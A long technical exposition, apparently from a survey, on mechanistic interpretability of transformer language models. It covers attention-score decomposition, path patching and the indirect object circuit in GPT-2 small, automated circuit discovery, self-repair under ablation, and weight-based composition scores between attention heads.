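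Suppose that two writers each contributed 2 to the score of 4. Removing either one lowers the attention weight by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.48. Testing writers one at a time would make both look unimportant. At a weight of 0.98 the slope is $0.98 \times 0.02$, or about 0.02, so the gradient estimate for removing one writer is even smaller, a drop of less than 0.04. Elhage and colleagues warned that when an induction head has an attention weight close to 1, gradient-based methods may attribute almost no effect to the token before the one it attends to, even though that token determined the match.

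A signal that adds the same amount to every source's score changes nothing. Scores of 9 and 5 give the same weights as scores of 4 and 0. A writer can therefore make a large contribution to a score and have no influence on where the head attends. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, allow for this by measuring how much a writer's contributions vary across sources:

$$\text{strength} = \text{std}_s\big(x_d^\top W_{QK}\,w_s\big),$$

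where $w_s$ is what the writer added at source $s$. Contributions of 5 and 5 give a strength of 0, and contributions of 2 and 0 give a strength of 1.

To test the measure, Chen and colleagues added up each component's strength over all later heads in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They did the same for MLPs with a similar measure. Among components of the same layer, the rank correlation between strength and the drop in prediction quality was between 0.72 and 0.96. Calculations with frozen quantities can therefore rank components roughly by importance. The test covers each component's total influence on later layers, so it is weaker evidence about any single connection.

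The row of scores still divides exactly among the writers, even though the weights don't. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use this in ACC++, the tracing method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. ACC++ keeps each signal's contribution to every source's score, removes some signals, and applies the real softmax to what is left. It chooses which signals to remove with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over a range of scores. Their earlier method used a linear substitute for softmax called relative attention. Kamath and colleagues also split scores exactly, and acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the attention pattern. Understanding why a head attended to one token may require knowing why it ignored the others.

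MLPs raise a similar difficulty because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of contributions from earlier components. For example, a simplified neuron might pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If one head adds 3 to its input and another adds −4, the neuron outputs 0. Removing the first head leaves the output at 0, while removing the second raises it to 3.

The formula for an attention score includes a separate term for each MLP, so the total remains exact. But if an early head influences a later one through an MLP, that influence is counted in the MLP's term, not the head's. Chen and colleagues trace it further back by dividing the MLP's credit among earlier components in proportion to what each added to the neuron's input. With inputs of 5 and −4, the shares would be 500% and −400%, so they limit how large shares can get when contributions nearly cancel.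 The researchers chose this limit rather than deriving it from the model.

### Biases and rotary positions

In GPT-2, queries and keys also include learned biases: $q_d = W_Qx_d + b_Q$ and $k_s = W_Kx_s + b_K$. Multiplying them out gives

$$\text{score}(d,s) = x_d^\top W_{QK}\,x_s + x_d^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K\,x_s + b_Q^\top b_K.$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source, so they have no effect after softmax. The third raises the attention scores of certain sources by the same amount for every destination.

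Franco and Crovella put all four terms back into a single matrix by appending a 1 to each vector:

$$\text{score}(d,s) = \begin{pmatrix}x_d\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}W_{QK} & W_Q^\top b_K\\ b_Q^\top W_K & b_Q^\top b_K\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_s\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, suppose the vectors have one entry each, with $x_d=2$, $x_s=3$, both weights equal to 1, $b_Q=1$ and $b_K=4$. The score is $(2+1)(3+4)=21$. The enlarged matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$, and multiplying it by $(2,1)$ on the left and $(3,1)$ on the right also gives 21. In GPT-2 small the enlarged matrix is 769 × 769, but its rank is still at most 64.

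Positions are harder to handle in many models newer than GPT-2, including Pythia, Llama and Gemma, which use rotary position embeddings. Each head in these models rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to the token's position, and no position is added to the stream. The QK matrix that acts on the stream vectors is therefore different for each distance between tokens. For example, suppose queries and keys have two entries and rotate by 90 degrees per position. A query and a key that are both $(1,0)$ before rotation then give a score of 1 at distance zero, 0 at distance one and −1 at distance two.

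ACC++ keeps one QK matrix per head by changing the token vectors instead. Let $R_i$ be the rotation for position $i$, and let $W^+$ be the pseudoinverse of a weight matrix, which turns a query or key back into a stream vector that would produce it. In the notation used here,

$$\text{score}(d,s) = \big[M_d\,(x_d+c_Q)\big]^\top W_{QK}\,\big[N_s\,(x_s+c_K)\big],$$

$$c_Q = W_Q^+b_Q,\quad c_K = W_K^+b_K,\quad M_d = W_Q^+R_dW_Q,\quad N_s = W_K^+R_sW_K.$$

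The constant vectors $c_Q$ and $c_K$ replace the biases, so appending a 1 is unnecessary. Multiplying $M_d$ by $W_Q$ gives $R_dW_Q$, so the head gets exactly the rotated query it would have computed, and the same goes for the key. Both changes preserve sums, so $M_d$ can act on each write separately.

This works only if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank and are conditioned well enough for the pseudoinverse to be numerically reliable. Franco and colleagues checked the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. It was below 1,000 for every head of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually far below. One singular value decomposition per head is then enough. However, the direction in the original stream to which a head responds changes with position, because the fixed directions apply only after the rotation.

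### Additional steps in newer models

Gemma 3 also normalises each query and key after computing it. Researchers can freeze the normalisation scale as they do LayerNorm's, but every head has its own. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes an anomaly in how the residual stream of trained Gemma 3 models develops across layers. Removing the query and key normalisation made the anomaly larger in trained models but had essentially no effect in a randomly initialised one, so the trained weights have apparently adapted to the normalisation.

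Gemma 2 caps its attention scores by replacing each scaled score $z$ with $50\tanh(z/50)$. A score of 10 becomes 9.9, and a score of 100 becomes 48. The QK matrix still gives the exact score before the cap, but the contributions from components that write to the residual stream no longer add up to the number that enters the softmax.

Both generations of Gemma also normalise an attention layer's combined output before adding it to the stream. The layer's heads then share a scale that depends on all of their outputs, so each head adds a separate vector only if that scale is held fixed. Chen and colleagues restrict their equations to the arrangement in GPT-2 and Pythia, which normalise only the layer's inputs.

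### Later components that erase earlier writes

Even where the sum is exact, a single term can be misleading because another term may cancel it. Since so many components share the stream, Elhage and colleagues suspected that some free up space by deleting what others wrote. They had seen hints of this in the weights, such as neurons whose output direction was nearly opposite to their input direction.

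Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads removing an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. They tracked the output $w$ of head 0.2 through later layers by computing $x\cdot w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is about 1 while $w$ is fully present in the residual stream $x$ and about 0 once it has gone. Over 300 texts, the median stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to $w$ and together removed about 91% of it.

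To test whether the six heads were responding to $w$, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the input to the heads' values. This raised the figure after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91. The erasure therefore works mostly by V-composition, with the heads reading $w$ and adding its negative.

Direct logit attribution does not account for this, because it multiplies the original write by the unembedding as if the write had survived. Janiak and colleagues picked four tokens whose unembedding directions lined up with head 0.2's output and built a prompt for each. One prompt said that something was in the cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model predicted "bottom" as the next word. Attribution credited head 0.2 with favoring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, its credit hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose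 between the words. The same swap greatly changed the contributions of other highly credited heads.

On 30 ordinary texts, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution on average. This result is for one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues designed the four prompts to expose the problem, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

Erasure can also distort an experiment on a single connection. Suppose a head writes $w$ and later heads respond by writing $-0.9w$, so a reader after them receives $0.1w$. If researchers remove the first head from the whole run, the response disappears too and the reader receives nothing. If they subtract $w$ only at the reader's input, the reader receives $-0.9w$, which it would not normally receive. The second experiment makes the connection look far more important than it is. Self-repair is a separate effect,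 in which later heads compensate for a component that researchers have removed.

### Linear arithmetic and features as directions

All of this arithmetic holds whatever the vectors mean. Much interpretability research also assumes that each recognisable property of the text corresponds to a direction in the stream. This assumption is also called linearity, but a model could violate it while every exact step in the table remained exact. It might, for instance, represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle. Writes would still add up and scores would still be bilinear, but the vectors for Monday and Wednesday would also have positive components along the direction pointing to Tuesday.

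Because the sum is exact, researchers can measure how much of a score their chosen directions fail to explain. Kamath and colleagues write the stream as a sum of learned features plus a remainder, and carry the remainder through to the score so that the terms still add up. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits scores into contributions from features and an unexplained part. If the unexplained part is small, the features are enough to account for the score on those prompts. But many sets of directions can add up to the same vector, so a small remainder does not show that the model treats those features as separate.

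## Testing one connection by intervention: path patching and the indirect object circuit

Splitting a score into contributions describes only the model's normal run. To find out what happens when one head stops passing information to another, researchers have to change only that connection and let the change affect the rest of the model. The standard method is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find the circuit behind the indirect object task.

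### The four runs

Path patching needs two prompts with the same structure. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The counterfactual prompt has three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so no name repeats and there is no right answer. A researcher runs the model four times to test whether a writer affects a reader's query.

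1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the writer its output from the counterfactual prompt. Hold all other heads at their saved clean outputs, and let the MLPs and LayerNorms recompute. Record the query that the reader would now form.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time, changing only the reader's query to the recorded one. Let everything after the reader recompute, and measure how much the logit difference falls.

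Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route from the writer to the reader that passes through another head. The same procedure works for keys and values, and for several readers at once. If the reader is the final state of the residual stream, the experiment measures the writer's effect on the logits, excluding any effect that passes through later heads. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

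### Direct and total effects

Ordinary patching, which changes a component's output and recomputes everything after it, measures the total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component stays as it was. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took both definitions from the theory of causal inference. If $Y$ is the measured output, $w$ and $w'$ are the component's normal and changed outputs, and $m(\cdot)$ stands for what all the other components then write,

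$$\text{total} = Y(w', m(w')) - Y(w, m(w)), \qquad \text{direct} = Y(w', m(w)) - Y(w, m(w)).$$

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head that depends on it adds another 1. Removing the first head has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −3. Suppose instead that the later head normally adds 0, and adds 1.5 when the first head is missing. The direct effect is still −2, but the total effect is −0.5.

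A head that writes at an earlier token can have a large total effect on the next-token logits, but it has no direct effect, because another head has to carry its output to the last position.

Wang and colleagues count more effects as "direct" than McGrath and colleagues do, because they let the MLPs between writer and reader recompute. Suppose a writer adds 1 to a reader's query along some direction, and an MLP between them responds by adding 2 more. The connection has a strength of 3 if the MLP is recomputed, but 1 if it is frozen, as the query term in the score formula would give. Path patching can therefore find a connection that an analysis of the two heads' weights misses. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also recomputes the MLPs, so its results are comparable with Wang and colleagues' in this respect.

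Freezing the other heads can also make the connection look stronger than it is, because any that normally erase the writer's output keep writing their old erasure in the third run.

### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards, using each group of heads they found as the readers in the next experiment.

Patching the routes from each head to the logits at the last token, "to", singled out five heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads supported the right answer. They are the name movers, which attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name token through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less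 than 20% for an average head. Patching the other two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These are negative name movers, which attend to names in the same way but lower their logits.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They examined the queries, since the values seemed only to carry the name, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) turned out to matter. Patching the routes from all four at once moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the name that repeats. The heads attend from "to" to the second "John" and pass on which name, and above all which position, the name movers should avoid.

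That information reaches the S-inhibition heads mainly through their values at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Patching the S-inhibition heads' queries had no significant effect, while patching their keys revealed three more heads with less clear attention patterns.

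The induction heads' keys at "went" depend in turn on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. This is the K-composition of the induction circuit. An induction head would normally help predict "went" again, but here its output marks "John" as repeated and gives the position of the first "John".

| Group | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Passes its output to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
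| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads (0.10: keys) |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | logits, for the attended name |
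| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | logits, against the attended name |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | logits, mainly once the name movers are gone |

Chen and colleagues later recovered the main connections without intervening. On 100 prompts, they traced credit backwards from the heads in each group and ranked the earlier heads that contributed through their queries, keys and values separately. The S-inhibition heads appeared in every trace through the name movers' queries, usually ranked first, but in only 48% of traces through the name movers' keys. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to focus on the queries. The induction and duplicate-token heads appeared in at least 95% of traces through the S-inhibition heads' values. The previous-token heads appeared in 98% of traces through the induction heads' keys.

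The circuit also suggests that if the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating both names should make it fail more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

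### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit $C$ against the full model $M$, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. Let $F$ be the average logit difference after such a replacement. They set three criteria.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit's logit difference, $F(C)$, to be close to the full model's, $F(M)$. The gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. This result depends on the MLPs, which all stayed in place. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them brought the logit difference down to −1.1.

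**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, each sufficient to give the answer. A researcher who finds only one gets a perfect faithfulness score but fails the completeness test, because removing all of that circuit's heads leaves nothing in $C$, while the model can still give the answer using the other circuit.

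The indirect object circuit did well when $K$ was a random set or a whole group such as the name movers. It failed the hardest test, in which a search built $K$ one head at a time, each time choosing from a random sample the head that widened the gap most. This search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

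**Minimality** requires every head $v$ to have a noticeable effect on the circuit's logit difference after some set $K$ of heads is removed. The effect is measured by $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$. For example, once 2.2 is removed, removing 4.11 lowers the logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31, even though 4.11 has no direct effect on the answer. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. Two of the backup heads changed the circuit's logit difference by only 0.04.

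A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the three less clear heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit did, but was easier to prove incomplete. So a good faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

### Testing a whole set of routes

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method from single connections to any set of routes through a model. They rewrite the network so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. Routes that are important under a hypothesis get the real text, and all others get a counterfactual text. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

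They used this to test the textbook account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. In that account, the induction heads take their queries and values directly from the token embeddings and their keys from a previous-token head. The account scored only 28% on a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads' input and 100% means matching the model's loss on every token.

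Some other first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they write a transformed copy of its identity that the induction heads can also read. Including those routes in the hypothesis raised the figure to 49%. The keys remained the least well explained, which suggests that the induction heads also use text from before the previous token. The scale is strict, because an improvement in the loss on a token counts against the hypothesis as much as a worsening does, but the simple circuit is still clearly only part of what these two heads do.

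### The choice of counterfactual

Path patching measures the effect of the difference between two prompts. Information that both prompts share stays in place, so the experiment can't detect a head that carries only shared information. For this reason, Wang and colleagues chose prompts with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary prompts from the task would still have contained the information that one name repeats.

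*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses a different counterfactual for the same task and model. It changes only the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The first two names are then the same in both prompts, so a head that only passes on one of them from its first occurrence has the same output in both and appears to play no part. Wang and colleagues' counterfactual also changes those names, so it would reveal the head. Two sound studies of the same behaviour can therefore find different circuits.

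Some prompts also have no natural counterfactual, which Chen and colleagues give as a reason to look for methods that don't need one. In an open-ended sentence, it may be unclear which words to change, and a replacement with a different number of tokens would shift every later token.

### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's queries, keys and values are counted as separate inputs. Of these, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final residual stream. Testing them by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

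Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed ACDC, which starts with the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time and replaces each edge's value with its value from the counterfactual prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out for the rest of the search. Each decision therefore depends on the earlier ones, and in one of their experiments the order of the edges affected the result.

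One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. On the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it measured logit difference, because these heads reduce that difference and removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

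The choice of replacement values also affects ACDC's results. On two toy transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it used values from counterfactual prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. Edge attribution patching avoids this with a first-order approximation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching the edge from writer $u$ to reader $v$ as

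$$\Delta M_{u\to v} \approx (z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v},$$

where $M$ is the measure, such as the logit difference, $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the writer's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $x_v$ is the reader's input on the clean prompt. The first factor is how much the writer's output changes, and the second is how sensitive the result is to a small change in what the reader receives. One backward pass gives the gradient at every reader's input, so each edge then costs only a dot product.

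The approximation is rough. When Syed and colleagues tested it on a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects of patching, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 between the two. They suggest using the fast method to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better on that task than the fast method alone.

The approximation fails completely where the gradient is zero. In the normal run, the KL divergence from the normal output is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. The gradient can also be close to zero when a head's attention is saturated.

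Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients to deal with both problems. It averages the gradient over $m$ inputs that lie between the counterfactual and the clean prompt:

$$\Delta M_{u\to v} \approx (z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\big)}{\partial x_v}.$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that $m=5$ was enough.

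Suppose a head has two sources with scaled scores of 4 and 0, and the counterfactual lowers the first score to 0. The first source's attention weight falls from 0.98 to 0.50, a drop of 0.48. The gradient at the clean prompt predicts a drop of only 0.07. If the five blended inputs give scores of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, the average gradient over those inputs predicts a drop of 0.39, which is much closer to the actual drop.

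For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, the costs are roughly as follows.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching, every edge separately | 65,000 | 0 |
| ACDC | 32,500 | 0 |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 |

ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows with about the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues describe the growth in compute as exponential, which overstates it. ACDC is still far too slow for a large model, where each pass also takes more compute. The gradient methods avoid most of this computation, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that they all still need a counterfactual, a second prompt whose tokens line up with the first.

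### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. They used path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over. The table lists the eight strongest as backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, and the others are more varied. Both negative name movers also worked less against the right answer, and 10.7 even began to support it.

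Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour, which they called the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as a general explanation. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how later layers' direct effects changed. Often a single later attention layer contributed more. Late MLPs that normally lowered the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

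McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained the negative name movers' part in self-repair. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to that word and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the residual stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. Together, heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the self-repair on the indirect object task through this effect. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are already predicting it, and more when they are not.

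Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

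In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. No attention layer or MLP comes after them, so only the final LayerNorm can cause it. Removing a head usually shrinks the scale that LayerNorm divides by, which enlarges everything else in the residual stream. This change also makes direct logit attribution inexact. For example, if the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shrinks the scale by about 2%, the remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

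Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, measured on the tokens where that effect was largest. Elsewhere they give the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also had to cap extreme values, and they describe the figure as a rough indication. Still, it shows that part of what looks like an organised response is a by-product of rescaling.

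Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that respond vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

More recent work disagrees about how much of the rest is backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is opposition between heads that was already present in the undamaged model. On the indirect object task, the seven heads whose responses followed the paper's proposed law all opposed the heads that researchers remove. The response depends on how far an ablation moves the ablated head's output, so zero ablation and mean ablation of the same head can produce different amounts of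 apparent repair.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures repair in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and separates the part due to weaker copy suppression from the part due to all other heads and MLPs. When the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve the answer, the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. When they removed twenty or more, the other heads and MLPs supplied at least twice as much as the weakening of copy suppression. The two results may be compatible, because the other heads and MLPs can also include components that normally oppose the answer and only oppose it less after the removal. Repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when the researchers stored the heads' weights at low precision instead of removing the heads, so deleting a component isn't the only way to cause it.

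### What an ablation measures

An ablation measures how well a model does without a component after the rest of the model has responded to its removal, not how much the component contributes in a normal run. The name movers have the largest direct effects in favour of the right answer, but removing all three reduces the logit difference by only 5%. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a component.

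Backup heads are also hard to find by removing one head at a time, because they do little while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to pick out the eight documented backups from the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone put a backup above a non-backup 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%. The second ranking works only if researchers already know which main heads to remove.

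Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still good enough for finding most of a circuit. Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when ablation underestimates their effect. Heads near the threshold are more likely to be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, because it disturbs the LayerNorm scale the most. They also recommend either freezing that scale or using path patching.

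Path patching only partly prevents other heads from compensating for a patch. Its third run holds other heads fixed, so none of them can compensate between the writer and the reader, but its fourth run recomputes everything after the reader. If a researcher patches the S-inhibition heads' route into the name movers' queries, backup heads in later layers can still respond to the name movers' changed output and make the connection look weaker. Measuring the name movers' attention as well as the logits avoids this, because their attention is computed before any later head can respond.

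## Scoring every pair of heads from the weights

Path patching tests connections on one set of prompts at a time and needs a counterfactual for each prompt. A model's weights are the same on every prompt, so a score computed from them alone can cover every pair of heads at once. The score shows whether a later head could read what an earlier one writes, but not whether it does so on a given prompt.

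### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard measure, the composition score. For a writer with output matrix $W$ and a reader with input matrix $R$, it is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W$ is always the writer's OV matrix, while $R$ depends on the route.

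| Route | Reader matrix $R$ |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | $(W^2_{QK})^\top$ |
| K-composition | $W^2_{QK}$ |
| V-composition | $W^2_{OV}$ |

The query case needs the transpose because the writer's output enters the attention score from the left. Without the transpose, the formula would give the K-composition score again.

Dividing by the two norms keeps the overall size of the weights from affecting the score. For example, doubling every entry of the writer matrix doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The reader matrix for keys is the whole QK matrix, not just $W_K$, so a key direction that no query can match adds nothing to the score.

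The singular value decomposition gives the score a geometric meaning. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared strength that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Wang, who calls the score the coupling coefficient, shows that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

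The shares on each side sum to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. Suppose a writer outputs along two perpendicular directions with strengths 3 and 1, which gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1. If a reader takes in the same directions with the same strengths, $C^2 = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and $C$ is about 0.91. If the reader's strengths are 1 and 3 instead, $C^2$ is 0.18 and $C$ is about 0.42, although both heads use the same plane.

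When both matrices have rank one, as for two MLP neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine between their directions. $C$ can reach 1 only in that case. Two heads that share all 64 of their directions with equal strength score 0.125, because each of the 64 matches adds $1/64^2$ to $C^2$.

### The chance level

The squared cosines between one direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a randomly oriented direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed one. Since $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines, its expected value for random orientations is also $1/d$, whatever the strengths are. In GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, this gives a $C$ of about 0.036. In Pythia-6.9B, where $d$ is 4,096, it is about 0.016, so raw scores from different models are not comparable.

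How far $C^2$ strays from $1/d$ by chance does depend on the strengths. Written with the shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$, the variance that Wang uses is

$$\text{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac1d\Big).$$

Each pair's z-score is the number of standard deviations between $C^2$ and its chance value, calculated by subtracting $1/d$ from $C^2$ and dividing by the square root of this variance.

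A large z-score can still mean a small overlap. Wang gives the example of heads 4.7 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small, which have a z-score of 15.7. With the same strengths but no overlap ($C^2 = 0$), the z-score would be −36, so a z-score of 15.7 means that $C^2$ is about 44% above chance (15.7/36). $C$ is then about 0.043, compared with 0.036 by chance.

### Whether strong directions should count more

The composition score is hard to interpret because its maximum depends on how evenly a head spreads its strength. Dividing the product's norm by the largest norm possible with the same strengths would remove this dependence, so two heads that share 64 equally strong directions would score 1. But the chance level would differ from pair to pair, and a pair that wrote and read every direction of the stream equally would also score 1. Wang rejects a similar normalisation because such a pair has no selective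 alignment.

Another remedy is to ignore the strengths. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines without weights:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{k,\ell}\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

For heads with 64 dimensions, the projection kernel ranges from 0 to 64. If the two heads' directions coincide or are perpendicular, the kernel equals the number of dimensions they share. It is 2 for both versions of the two-direction example above. Its chance level in GPT-2 small is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

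The two measures rank all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, however, the correlations are only between −0.25 and 0.19, so the choice of measure matters most for the pairs that researchers would pick out as connections.

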